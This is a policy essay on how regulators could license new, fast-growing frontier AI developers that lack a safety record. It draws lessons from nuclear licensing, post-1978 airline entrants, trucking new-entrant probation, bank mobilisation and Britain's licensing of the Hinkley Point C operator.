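# Licensing new and fast-growing AI developers before they have a safety record

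## Why can a new AI developer not show a safety culture?

A licence is a legal permission that a company needs to carry on an activity, and that a regulator can limit, suspend or withdraw. Governments require one to run a nuclear reactor, an airline or a bank. Before granting it, the regulator checks the equipment and whether the organisation has the people, money and habits to keep a hazardous activity under control. The organisation is hard to judge when it is a newcomer, meaning a company seeking its first permission for such an activity, however experienced its staff or owners. Licensing is still mostly a proposal for frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, so a government that adopted it would have to assess newcomers from the start.

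Some new AI developers are very well equipped. In July 2026 Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the laboratory Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. SSI said a new investment from the chipmaker Nvidia would multiply its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). By late August it had raised $7 billion and might soon unveil a model, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026). Mirendil, whose chief executive co-led a team at Google DeepMind, launched in June 2026 with $200 million and announced another $1 billion five months later, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026).

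Suppose a new company applies for a licence to train a frontier model. It has money, chips and staff who have built such models elsewhere, though it has released nothing. The law requires it to have a sound safety culture, but most of the evidence for one comes from operating.

### What the licence would depend on

Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in 1986, in their review of the Chernobyl accident. A few years later, they found that people were using it without agreeing on what it meant. Their report *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), usually cited as INSAG-4, defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes", in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". More generally, safety culture is the shared values and habits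 that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims.

The same experts divided safety culture into a framework, which management sets up, and the attitudes of staff at every level who work within it. They did not think the framework was enough, since people can follow good procedures mechanically. Several of their questions for judging a plant concern how staff act under pressure, such as whether they keep to a procedure when a quicker method is available, or stop and think when something unforeseen happens. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might discover, the evening before a launch, that a test for dangerous capabilities ran on the wrong version of the model. Whether the engineer speaks up, and what the launch manager then does, depends on the company's safety culture, but a company that has never launched anything has not yet faced such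 a situation.

Organisational capability is the people, skills, money, structure and procedures an organisation needs to control its hazards. A company can have capability without a safety culture, if it employs excellent safety engineers but always overrules them, or a safety culture without capability, if its staff are conscientious but do not know how to test for the danger they face. The Nuclear Institute's *Organisational Capability Working Group*, a British industry body, counts lack of capability as a common theme in major accidents, and names Bhopal and Fukushima. In Great Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may grant a site licence once it is satisfied that the applicant has adequate organisational capability and arrangements to manage nuclear safety. ONR's guidance for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), also states that the board and leadership must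 establish and maintain a safety culture. Although the term "safety culture" came from the nuclear industry, the stated test for a licence there relies more on capability, which is easier to check.

When a company applies for a licence to train a model, the model does not exist yet, so the regulator can examine only the company. Checks on the model itself have to come later. Governments already act on individual models at that stage. For example, before the public launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI limited a preview to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for assessing the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

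Some reasons also apply to established developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor can assess a system correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. Developers keep many versions of their models at once, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, and the version outsiders see may be the best behaved. Switching on a new tool or loosening a filter can change the risk of a model that has already passed its tests. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the safeguards of the public service. The paper also points out that knowing how a company governs itself helps an auditor decide how far to trust the other information it provides. In licensing, this may be the most important argument, because the regulator will get nearly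 all its information from the applicant.

### Arrangements, habits and history

"No track record" can mean that a new developer lacks a history of operation, settled habits or written arrangements. Of these, it can produce only the written arrangements on demand. In a few weeks, a start-up with a competent lawyer can write a safety policy, a chart of responsibilities, an incident-reporting procedure and a list of test results that would halt a training run.

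*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for governing the most capable models, suggested that a licence to develop them might require practices such as a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Both are worth having, but a newcomer can set up the register in an afternoon, and an empty register doesn't show whether people would use it.

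A description of a safety culture is easily accepted in place of the culture itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on the criterion of a strong risk culture because the developer's framework explicitly mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The assessment was openly grading documents, but a licensing authority that graded in the same way would reward developers for what they wrote, whether or not they practised it. The nuclear experts of 1991 predicted that every organisation that read their description of a good safety culture would reply that it already did all this.

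Habits take longer to form. People bring some from previous jobs, and a start-up whose staff all came from one careful laboratory would have a head start. More often the staff come from several places with different customs, and some may have left because they disliked those customs. The habits that matter for the licence are the organisation's, such as who gives way when a test result conflicts with a launch date, and colleagues settle these over many such conflicts. Some conflicts arise before any release, in training runs, security and the internal use of models, so even a new developer can offer some evidence of its habits. ONR's inspectors likewise expect a new nuclear organisation to have its arrangements for managing organisational change running early enough for "a period of demonstrated effectiveness", typically before the licensing decision, according to ONR's *LC 36*, the guide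 to its licence condition on organisational capability. They also look beyond the organisation chart to check whether the people in post can do the work.

A company's history can be evidence of good habits but doesn't guarantee them, because a company can operate for years with bad habits and good luck. The IAEA's experts wrote that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture "in the long term". Over a short period, performance also reflects chance.

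### When the company has a record and its staff do not

A developer's good safety record can lose much of its value as evidence when the developer grows. Suppose a developer had 300 employees when it released the models on which its reputation rests, and has 1,200 eighteen months later. Even if nobody has left, three in four employees had no part in the record. With ordinary turnover, the share is higher. In general, if a company's staff has grown by a factor of g since a given date, at most 1/g of its current employees worked there before that date.

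A developer's computing power can outgrow its working habits even if it hires no one. Dina relates that Daniel Levy, one of SSI's founders, described the company's approach as a small team operating a big computer, and remarked on receiving Nvidia's money that the computer had just got bigger. A dozen people who check each other's work informally may do it well on a modest training run, but their past runs cannot show whether the same informal checks are enough at ten times the scale.

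Nuclear regulators treat change in an organisation as a hazard in its own right. The British licence condition requires the operator to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order it to halt a change. Inspectors watch for simultaneous changes whose effects add up, and for what ONR calls "salami slicing", where a company splits a large change into small ones that each look harmless. A fast-growing AI company could do this unintentionally if each team hires only a few people at a time but the new hires together replace the company's culture.

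An old safety record still has some value after an influx of new staff, because experienced staff teach new ones and procedures carry over. But the record dates from before the influx, so it doesn't show how well that teaching works.

### The regulator's two errors

The regulator still has to decide whether to license a new developer, and it could refuse one that would have been safe or license one that is unsafe.

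Wrongly refusing a licence hurts the company's founders, employees and investors. It also hurts people who will never know what they lost, such as customers who would have had a better or cheaper model. If the rejected company would have been more careful than those already in business, the public loses some safety as well. Established developers gain, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation can increase their power. They also warned that a heavy regulatory burden could hold back research that makes AI safer, and they wanted subsidies and support for smaller organisations. Several of these researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which a high barrier to entry would protect. That is a reason to be wary of their case for licensing and perhaps to take their warnings about regulation more seriously.

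If a regulator licenses a developer it should have refused, a serious accident or misuse may hurt the company too, but most of the damage would fall on people who had no say. The company can pay compensation only up to the value of its assets and insurance. Officials are more likely to be blamed for a disaster caused by a company they licensed than for a product that nobody got to use. This gives them a personal reason to refuse licenses, though a government that wants investment may push them to grant them.

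Let q be the probability that the applicant is unsafe, A the loss from admitting an unsafe developer and R the loss from refusing a safe one. Admission has the lower expected loss when q × A is less than (1 − q) × R, which means q must be below R/(A + R). If A and R are equal, the regulator should admit any applicant that is more likely safe than not. If A is nineteen times R, the regulator needs to be 95% sure that the applicant is safe. Nobody has good figures for A and R, and since the losses fall on different people, adding them together is already a political choice. The formula is still useful for locating disagreements, because two people who agree on how likely a start-up is to be unsafe can disagree about licensing it if they have different estimates of A.

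A regulator that requires a safety record must refuse every new developer, including safe ones. If operating without a licence is also illegal, those developers can never build a record, so the refusal is permanent. If the regulator requires only documents, it will license any developer that can write them.

### How little a short clean record proves

A few uneventful releases do not remove the difficulty. Suppose each release independently carries the same chance p of a serious incident. The chance of n clean releases in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the chance of an incident per release. If p were any higher, a run of n clean releases would have less than a 5% chance.

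| Clean releases in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious incident per release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For longer runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by n. It is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a developer with ten clean releases may be far safer than 26% suggests. But ten clean releases cannot rule out a high failure rate. A developer whose releases went badly wrong one time in five would still get through ten without an incident about 11% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean releases. With no releases, every value of p fits the record equally well.

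The same arithmetic shows how slowly a record separates safe developers from unsafe ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator thinks an applicant is equally likely to be safe, with a 2% chance of a serious incident per release, or unsafe, with a 10% chance. A safe developer has an 82% chance of completing ten releases without a serious incident, and an unsafe one has a 35% chance, so ten clean releases lower the probability that the applicant is unsafe from 50% to 30%. Lowering it to the 5% that the nineteen-to-one regulator needs would take 35 clean releases.

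Real releases are weaker evidence than this because they are not independent. A company's models share staff, code, training data and safeguards. If ten releases are variants of one model behind the same filter, they all share any flaw in that filter. The ten releases are then closer to a single trial, for which the bound is 95%.

A developer's releases also differ from one another. A frontier developer's next model is usually meant to be more capable than its last, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, both during development and after release. Even an unchanged model may gain new tools, lose a filter or acquire ten times as many users. Developers may handle later releases better because they learn from early mistakes, but a run of weak models released without incident is weak evidence that a strong one will be safe. A record can also be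 clean because nobody noticed an incident. If someone copies a model's weights without being detected, the company may believe and report that nothing has happened.

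## Are newcomers to hazardous industries less safe, and does probation help?

When an applicant has no track record, a regulator can estimate its risk by looking at how similar newcomers fared. Forecasters call such a group of past cases a reference class. There have been too few frontier AI developers to form a useful one, but other industries have admitted dozens or thousands of newcomers. Researchers have compared new US airlines, trucking companies and banks with established ones. Many of those newcomers served a probation, an initial period in which the regulator lets a business operate but restricts it or watches it more closely.

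### New airlines after 1978

Before 1978, a federal board controlled American air fares and routes. According to *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991), the board had not approved a new trunk airline (a large carrier on the main routes) for decades. When the government lifted those controls, dozens of companies entered the market. The safety rules stayed in force, and a new airline still needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

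The most alarming comparison came from Barnett and Higgins (1989), who calculated in *Airline Safety* the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die, weighting each fatal accident by the share of passengers it killed. In 1979–86, this risk was twelve times as high on the new jet airlines as on the established trunk airlines. But 16 of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths and the other three had one fatal accident each, according to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the economic research. If one of those three flights had landed safely, the ratio would have been closer to eight, assuming all three accidents were equally deadly. McKenzie, who wanted more deregulation, also pointed out how few accidents the result depended on.

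Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler reached a much milder conclusion in the same year. They compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones over 1982–85 on maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, near midair collisions and accidents. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, reports that they could not show that the newcomers had a worse safety record, and found weak evidence that they spent relatively more on maintenance. McKenzie adds that the newcomers' accident rate was higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison covered only four years and 25 mostly small new airlines, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

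Rose compares other economists' studies, which reached different conclusions. Evans studied 105 airlines over 1971–87 and estimated that newcomers had fewer than half as many accidents as established airlines, other things equal. He thought this might be because the FAA was watching them more closely. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found no significant difference on five of six safety measures for 1979–85, but newcomers had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for established airlines. Oster (2012) judged that small numbers made the newcomers' effect on safety hard to assess, and that the effect was not large.

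The fullest comparison of new and established airlines is *Aviation Safety* (1996), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The report covers 262 scheduled airlines from 1990 to 1994 and counts an airline as new for its first five years. Of the 79 new airlines, 29 flew large aircraft and 50 were commuter airlines with smaller planes. An incident is an event short of an accident that affects or could affect safety, such as an engine malfunction. An enforcement action is the FAA's response to an apparent breach of the rules.

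| Per 100,000 departures, 1990–94 | New large | Established large | New commuter | Established commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The new large airlines had a much higher accident rate than the established ones, but it is based on only four accidents in about 300,000 departures. At the established airlines' rate, they would have had about one. Large and commuter newcomers together had 13 accidents, compared with about eight expected at the established rate. If the newcomers were as safe as established airlines, chance would still produce 13 or more accidents about one time in twenty. This evidence is too weak to base a licensing policy on, but it should be taken into account.

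Incidents are common enough to give firmer results. The newcomers had 176, a rate 52% above that of the established airlines. Enforcement actions are even more common but harder to interpret, because the FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones, and more inspections uncover more violations. Dividing by inspections removes some of this bias. The FAA opened roughly 13 enforcement actions per thousand inspections of new large airlines and 5 per thousand inspections of established ones, which reduces the gap from eightfold to between two- and threefold. This correction is rough because some cases began with air traffic controllers or employees rather than with inspections.

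In a quick comparison of jet airlines for 1991–95, Savage found that newcomers' combined rate of accidents and incidents was 50% higher than established airlines', but that newcomers had fewer pilot deviations for the amount they flew. Savage had no time to adjust for differences between the airlines and called for a more careful study. Savage's crude estimate was that replacing the newcomers with established airlines would have saved about 1.3 lives a year, a small number because newcomers flew so little of the country's traffic.

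GAO also found that new commuter airlines started with about the same incident rate as established ones, reached twice that rate in their third year and then improved. The rate for new large airlines more than tripled between the first year and the second. An airline that had just finished its first year without trouble was therefore, on average, entering a period with a higher incident rate.

### What newness stands for

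These studies disagree partly because they count different things. In the early studies of all accidents, many of them nonfatal, newcomers look little worse, and sometimes better. They look much worse in studies of fatal accidents, where a handful of crashes determines the result. Rose's own statistical work fits this pattern. Airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, other things equal, but the effect of experience on total accidents was weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

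The researchers also disagreed about who was new. Kanafani and Keeler classed Continental and Braniff as newcomers because both had re-emerged from bankruptcy, although they added terms to their model to allow for this. They classed Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, though each had previously flown within a single state. The charter airline World had two accidents in 1981–85 and so few flights that its fatal accident rate was 51 per million departures. Studies of fatal accidents counted it as new because it was new to scheduled interstate flights, although it had plenty of flying experience.

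New airlines may have had more incidents for reasons other than inexperience. FAA officials told GAO that they did not know the cause, but guessed that fleets had grown faster than the companies could train staff and maintain aircraft. GAO was also concerned about shaky finances, and about contracted-out maintenance after the FAA's review of ValuJet, a fast-growing airline whose 1996 crash killed 110 people. Ten years earlier, GAO had reported that many of the airlines the FAA picked for in-depth inspection contracted out much of their maintenance and training, had recently expanded or changed their operations, or had financial or labour troubles. Old aircraft are another possible cause, since new airlines with little money tend to buy second-hand.

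Profitability probably affects safety in its own right. In Rose's data on 35 airlines over three decades, a five-percentage-point rise in operating margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines, with no clear sign of it among the largest. Savage was cautious about the finding because three-quarters of the data came from before deregulation, when richer airlines may simply have been quicker to buy safer jets.

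A researcher who wants to know whether being new is itself dangerous should adjust for factors such as old aircraft and thin finances. But a licensing authority has to decide about the whole company, so an unadjusted comparison is closer to the risk it would be accepting. The adjusted studies are more useful for deciding what to examine. If most of the extra risk comes from fast growth, weak finances and poorly supervised contractors, the regulator can ask about each before it grants the licence, and can leave alone the newcomers that have none of these problems. More than half of the new airlines GAO studied had no incidents, and 10 of the 29 new large airlines accounted for 141 of the 190 enforcement actions against that group.

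Later experience weakly supports this reading. For 1996–2005 the South Florida Sun-Sentinel calculated 0.021 fatal accidents per 100,000 flights for the busiest low-fare airlines serving its region and 0.025 for the six major airlines, an insignificant difference. A consultant told the newspaper that by then nearly all the low-fare airlines had new aircraft and their own maintenance departments, and the FAA had replaced its random inspections with a more systematic programme. Flouris and Reyes, in *Safety Performance Comparisons in Scheduled U.S. Carrier Operations*, argue that low-cost airlines had the better safety record in 2000–04. But low-cost airlines aren't necessarily new, since Southwest had been flying for decades, and a study of the largest low-cost airlines of 2005 leaves out those that hadn't survived.

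### New hauliers and their crashes

The numbers are much larger in road haulage. In September 1999, about 508,500 carriers were registered to operate across state lines in the United States, and about 90,500 of them had registered within the previous two years (Wright 2000, *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat*). Most of the new carriers had one or two trucks. Some had already operated within one state or abroad. Other newcomers in this industry are old companies that have reopened under new names.

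Wright used a federal scoring system that ranked carriers by their crash rates and marked the worst quarter as deficient. Of the new carriers with a score, 47.7% were deficient, against 23.7% of the experienced ones. These figures cover only carriers with at least two crashes, because the system did not score the many new carriers with one crash or none. A company with two trucks and a year on the road must crash unusually often to be scored. Experienced carriers also needed two crashes, but they had more trucks and more years in which to reach that number, so the requirement selected less strongly for those that crashed often.

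The scores for drivers' conduct don't have that two-crash condition, and the new carriers did worse on them too. About 55% of the new carriers scored deficient, compared with 27% of the experienced ones, based mainly on roadside inspections and traffic stops. An earlier government brief, FHWA's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1999), found that carriers complied better with the safety rules the longer they had been in business, and described this as a learning curve. Some of the improvement may come from less compliant carriers closing down.

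More recent data allow a better comparison. *New Entrant Training and Testing* (Stowe, 2024), a presentation for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), reports on 174,247 carriers that completed the agency's probation programme between 2015 and 2020. FMCSA compared them with four times as many randomly chosen experienced carriers of similar size. In the two years after completing the programme, the newcomers had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4.26 for the experienced carriers, and 0.26 fatal crashes, compared with 0.14. The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The main weakness is that FMCSA counted crashes per vehicle and not per mile, so part of the gap could arise if new owners drive each truck more miles. The experienced carriers had also already survived the years in which the worst companies go out of business.

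Stowe also shows new carriers' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rising from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022. That increase is weak evidence about the average newcomer's safety, because the number of newcomers also grew. New carrier registrations rose from 8,500 a month in 2019 to 17,000 a month in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*. An agency statistician quoted in the article found that carriers that entered in 2018 had few crashes in their first year and more as time went on. These are counts of crashes, so growing fleets may account for much of the rise.

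### Eighteen months of probation

These carriers went through the New Entrant Safety Assurance Program, which has been in force since 2003. Congress had asked for closer oversight because studies showed that new carriers broke basic safety-management rules much more often than established operators and received less supervision (FMCSA 2009). A new carrier can put its trucks on the road once it has registered, obtained insurance and received provisional permission to operate.

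For the next 18 months, FMCSA monitors how the carrier's drivers and vehicles do in roadside inspections. It also audits the carrier once there are enough records to examine, under the federal rule *New entrant safety monitoring procedures* (eCFR). FMCSA tells carriers to expect this audit within their first 12 months. An auditor visits the business or reviews documents the carrier sends in to check for basic safety management.

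Since the rules were revised in 2008, any one of 16 violations means automatic failure. The list in the eCFR includes having no programme to test drivers for alcohol and drugs, and using a driver the company knows has tested positive; a single occurrence of either is enough. A carrier that fails must submit a plan to correct the problems. One that passes and completes the 18 months gets permanent registration.

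The programme has no check before the trucks start operating. In 1999 Congress told the government to make sure applicants knew the safety rules, and to consider an examination. The first version of the programme only required applicants to certify their own knowledge, and the 2008 revision dropped that requirement without replacing it with an exam, according to FreightWaves' *The safety audit comes after the trucks are already rolling*. In 2012 Congress ordered an exam. Twelve years later, Stowe admitted in a presentation that the agency was ten years late. FMCSA is still considering an exam among other options, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA advances New Entrant proficiency exams rulemaking*.

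Barely half of the audits take place on time, mostly because there are too many new carriers for the staff available, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The Truckload Carriers Association's *FMCSA Modernization Reform* (2026) proposes vetting every applicant before it starts operating and making provisional permission depend on a real review that includes an on-site examination. The association's members would face fewer new competitors, but their criticism of the present arrangement is hard to fault, because probation is mainly a waiting period when audits often don't happen on schedule.

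### Whether the audit makes carriers safer

FMCSA puts every new carrier through the programme, so there is no control group to show how many would have crashed without it. Stowe's comparison shows that newcomers are still less safe than experienced carriers after completing the programme, though they might have been even less safe without the audit.

Two training trials in Montana provide better evidence on whether a regulator can improve a newcomer's conduct. FMCSA wanted to know whether early training would help very small companies develop a safety culture, since 99% of new carriers run fewer than 15 vehicles and are too small to employ a safety specialist. According to FMCSA's *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015), trainers gave 221 new carriers half a day of individual instruction on the regulations in 2005–06. For homework, they asked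 the carriers to fill in the paperwork for the safety audit and have someone critique it, and about half did.

By Stowe's figures, carriers that did the homework had 0.06 crashes per driver and those that skipped it had 0.065, while untrained new carriers in nearby states averaged 0.112. Only the homework group did significantly better than the untrained carriers in roadside inspections. An inspector would therefore have rated the homework group well above the group that skipped it, although the two crashed about equally often. The groups had only 117 and 104 carriers, so this could be chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating good inspection results as a measure of safety.

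The second trial, in 2010–12, was more ambitious. Managers had to attend in person and discuss the material in small groups, and they agreed in advance to do the homework and take a mock audit. They also met a business mentor, who explained how a small carrier could afford to follow the rules. Depending on the year, 3% to 6% of the trained carriers later failed the real audit, compared with 17% to 39% of the untrained ones. Within 600 days, 6.5% of the trained carriers had become inactive, compared with 22.5% of the others.

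The effect on crashes was smaller. Trained carriers had 0.067 crashes per driver, 21% fewer than the 0.085 for untrained carriers. Stowe's slides give the reduction as nearly 30%, which seems to come from the untrained carriers' rate being 27% higher. The difference was significant only at the 90% level. The analysis also left out 39 participants who never completed the mock audit, and they may well have been the least careful. Both trials compared Montana with its neighbours, so differences in roads, traffic or enforcement could explain some of the results.

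Even so, the training looks promising and cost little, and it was the only one of these measures meant to change how newcomers run their businesses before bad habits set in. Audit results improved a lot while crashes fell only modestly, which is what one would expect from carriers that had rehearsed the audit.

### New banks

Banking regulators have taken probation further than the other regulators. But a bank failure differs from an accident in that it costs depositors, creditors or the deposit insurer money and may not injure anyone. Regulators also accept that some new banks will fail as a consequence of competition, and try to make sure they can close without much disruption. A high failure rate among new banks may therefore reflect bad luck or a weak business plan as much as carelessness.

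In Britain a new bank can enter in stages. Before 2013 an applicant had to build nearly all its systems before knowing whether it would get a licence, and investors were reluctant to pay for them. The regulators then introduced an optional stage called mobilisation. They authorise a bank that meets the main requirements but is still unfinished, and restrict what it may do, normally by capping its total deposits at £50,000. The bank has up to 12 months to hire the remaining staff, complete its computer systems and raise the rest of its capital. The regulators lift the restriction if they are satisfied; otherwise the bank has to give up its licence.

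Mobilisation lets a new bank exist before it is allowed to grow, and the cap makes this stage nearly harmless to depositors. But it cannot show how the bank will behave when it is large. The online bank Monzo received a restricted licence in August 2016 and had the restriction lifted the following April. In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £21 million for weak controls against financial crime. The failings were mostly from October 2018 to August 2020, well after probation had ended, when Monzo's customer numbers were rising far faster than its controls improved. In August 2020 the regulator also barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but the bank went on to sign up more than 34,000 of them.

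American rules let a new bank take deposits but require it to hold more capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer pay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, has traditionally required new banks to keep capital of at least 8% of assets for their first three years. During that time they also need its approval to change their business plan substantially. In 2009 the FDIC extended the period to seven years for the banks it supervised, after finding that young banks were over-represented among the failures of the financial crisis and that most of these had failed between their fourth and seventh years. It returned to three years in 2016, partly because hardly anyone was founding banks.

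Research supports the FDIC's view of the timing. The economist Robert DeYoung followed banks founded in the early 1980s and found that they were less likely to fail than small established banks at first, while they still had plenty of their original capital. After a few years they became more likely to fail, and later the difference faded. FDIC economists who studied banks founded between 2000 and 2008 found that they failed more than twice as often as small established banks. Those banks were young during the worst crisis in decades, so their failure rate is a poor forecast for new banks in general. In both periods, the low failure rate in the first years did very little to predict the rate in later years.

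### What a probation can be expected to do

Probation is best at catching companies that don't meet basic requirements. In the Montana comparison, between a sixth and two-fifths of untrained carriers failed an audit of such requirements, and without the audit many of them would presumably have carried on as they were. A regulator could check most of these basics before a company starts operating, such as whether a haulier has arranged to test its drivers for drugs. Waiting for the first audit to check them allows a year of avoidable risk.

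Limiting size reduces harm more directly. No statistical study is needed to show that a bank holding £50,000 of deposits cannot lose its depositors more than that, however badly its managers behave. The haulage programme has no such scope limit (a condition that caps what a licensee may do), so a new carrier may buy as many trucks as it can afford during its 18 months. But a cap only helps when the harm grows with whatever the regulator caps. Limiting an AI developer's number of users would restrain some kinds of misuse but would not prevent the theft of a dangerous model's weights, which could happen before the model had any users.

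There is little good evidence that probation improves conduct. The best comes from the Montana trials, where carriers got instruction, practice and advice as well as ordinary supervision, and even there the effect on crashes is uncertain. Supervision alone may deter some carelessness, as Evans suspected it did among airlines, but none of these studies isolates that effect.

Regulators may have underestimated how much the length of a probation matters. New airlines had their worst incident rates from the second year onwards, new banks often failed after their third year, and new hauliers still crashed twice as often as their peers in the two years after their probation ended. A company usually starts small, with fresh capital and its founders' full attention, and is most at risk later, when it has grown and its money is running down. A probation with a fixed end date can easily end just before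 this riskier period. An alternative is a growth trigger, which automatically requires a new review when a company's size or activity increases by a stated amount. This would suit AI developers better than a fixed term, since SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold in less time than an American haulier spends on probation.

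## How did Britain license a company that had never run a reactor?

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, licenses a new company while the company still has little that could hurt anyone, then makes it get permission before each major step. Reviews therefore come when the activity grows, much as they would under a growth trigger, and newcomers face no fixed probation period.

The best-documented case is Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in Somerset with two reactors of a French design, the EPR. The French electricity company EDF and Centrica, the owner of British Gas, formed NNB Generation Company (NNB GenCo) to build and run it, with EDF holding 80% and Centrica 20%. EDF already ran nuclear stations in France and Britain, but NNB GenCo had never built or run anything. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) granted it a site licence in November 2012, after more than three years of assessment.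 It was the first site licence for a new British nuclear power station in 25 years.

### A licence without permission to build

The licence did not allow NNB GenCo to start building anything important to nuclear safety. According to World Nuclear News' *First site licence for UK new build*, the company still needed further consent from ONR, environmental permits and planning permission, and the regulators had not finished assessing the reactor design. But the licence did subject the company to 36 conditions on matters such as training, incidents, design changes, construction and commissioning. ONR can use these conditions to set stages at which the company must stop and get permission before continuing.

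Britain licensed NNB GenCo before most of the company's organisation existed. ONR's *NNB GenCo Licence Condition 36* (2012) argued that granting the licence would strengthen ONR's influence over how the company developed. Until then ONR could only advise the company and threaten to refuse the licence, but it could enforce the licence's conditions afterwards.

A drawback of an early licence is that once investors have committed money on the strength of it, a regulator will find it harder to take the licence away or refuse the next consent. When the British licence was granted, EDF had not yet decided to pay for the power station, and World Nuclear News quoted its head of new build calling the licence a "vote of confidence" in the company. The arrangement works only if the regulator is still willing to say no after investors have committed their money.

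### What ONR checked under condition 36

Condition 36, on organisational capability, requires a licensee to control reorganisations and to have enough money and people to run its site safely. The inspector relied on meetings with NNB GenCo over three years, a two-day visit in December 2011 and a large set of company documents.

The inspector used the meetings to influence the company's arrangements as well as to check them. This probably improved the arrangements, but it also meant that ONR was judging something it had helped to design, and that the person recommending approval had worked with the applicant for three years. A senior inspector accepted the assessment in September 2012. According to the document's revision history, another inspector peer-reviewed it in late December, the month after ONR granted the licence.

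Funding was the hardest thing to check because the owners had not yet agreed to spend most of the money. NNB GenCo cited a draft of its management prospectus, which stated that its shareholders would provide adequate funds. It also emailed ONR a proposed amendment to its company manual that would require the funding process to let it meet its responsibilities. ONR also asked the government's energy department for an assurance about the company's financial standing. The inspector found this sufficient, though none of it showed that funds had been set aside. Centrica pulled out of the project in February 2013, less than three months after the licence was granted.

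The main evidence about the company's staff was the nuclear baseline, a list of the roles whose holders could affect nuclear safety and the posts that carry those roles. NNB GenCo's managers first compiled theirs from their own knowledge and judgement. The company later tied it to a framework of the skills each task required, which the inspector considered a firmer basis. The list recorded which posts were vacant and where the company was vulnerable, for example because only one person had a particular expertise. The board received figures on it every month.

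A newcomer can produce a nuclear baseline before it operates, and this is much more informative than a general safety policy. The company has to decide which jobs matter, and the regulator can count the vacant posts and ask to meet the people in the filled ones. An AI developer could make a similar list of the people authorised to stop a training run, approve a release or change who has access to a model's weights. However, a company that misunderstands its hazards will leave out some of the roles that matter, and the regulator's count of vacancies will not include them.

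On the December visit, the inspector asked a sample of staff in baseline roles a standard set of questions. They knew reasonably well what the baseline was for and how their own jobs affected nuclear safety. The human resources department, which owned the procedures being inspected, had assessed those procedures itself five days earlier. Preparation may partly explain the good impression, as with the Montana hauliers who rehearsed their safety audit. The questions tested whether staff understood their responsibilities, most of which nobody at the company had yet had to carry out.

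NNB GenCo planned to buy its design from EDF and most of its construction from contractors, so ONR also required it to be an "intelligent customer", an organisation that understands bought-in work well enough to specify, check and reject it. The company had defined the roles this involved and marked them on its organisation charts, and ONR accepted the arrangements as adequate for a licence. At the time, though, the company had very little construction work to check or reject.

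The evidence was strongest on reorganisation. NNB GenCo had a written procedure that required the manager proposing a change to compare the options and grade the change by its importance to nuclear safety. Important changes needed a fuller risk assessment and a plan, and the most important needed approval from the board and agreement from ONR. The company began using this procedure in early 2011, well over a year before it received its licence. It had taken one significant change, the creation of a directorate to run the Hinkley project, through the whole procedure and later reviewed how the change had worked. The inspector could read the proposal, the committee's minutes and the review, which recorded what the company had actually done, though only in one case.

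The inspector rated the company "adequate" because its arrangements were "sufficiently well advanced for this stage of the project". The report also gives weight to the staff's enthusiasm and the company's "strong forward momentum". I would expect both at almost any well-funded start-up, so they are little help in telling a safe newcomer from an unsafe one.

### A rehearsal in 2014

EDF put off its decision to invest, and the project slowed. NNB GenCo closed the site for a time and in September 2013 cut its workforce, mainly by letting contractors go. Preparatory work resumed in March 2014. ONR had planned to monitor the company as it grew, but for much of two years the company was waiting for money.

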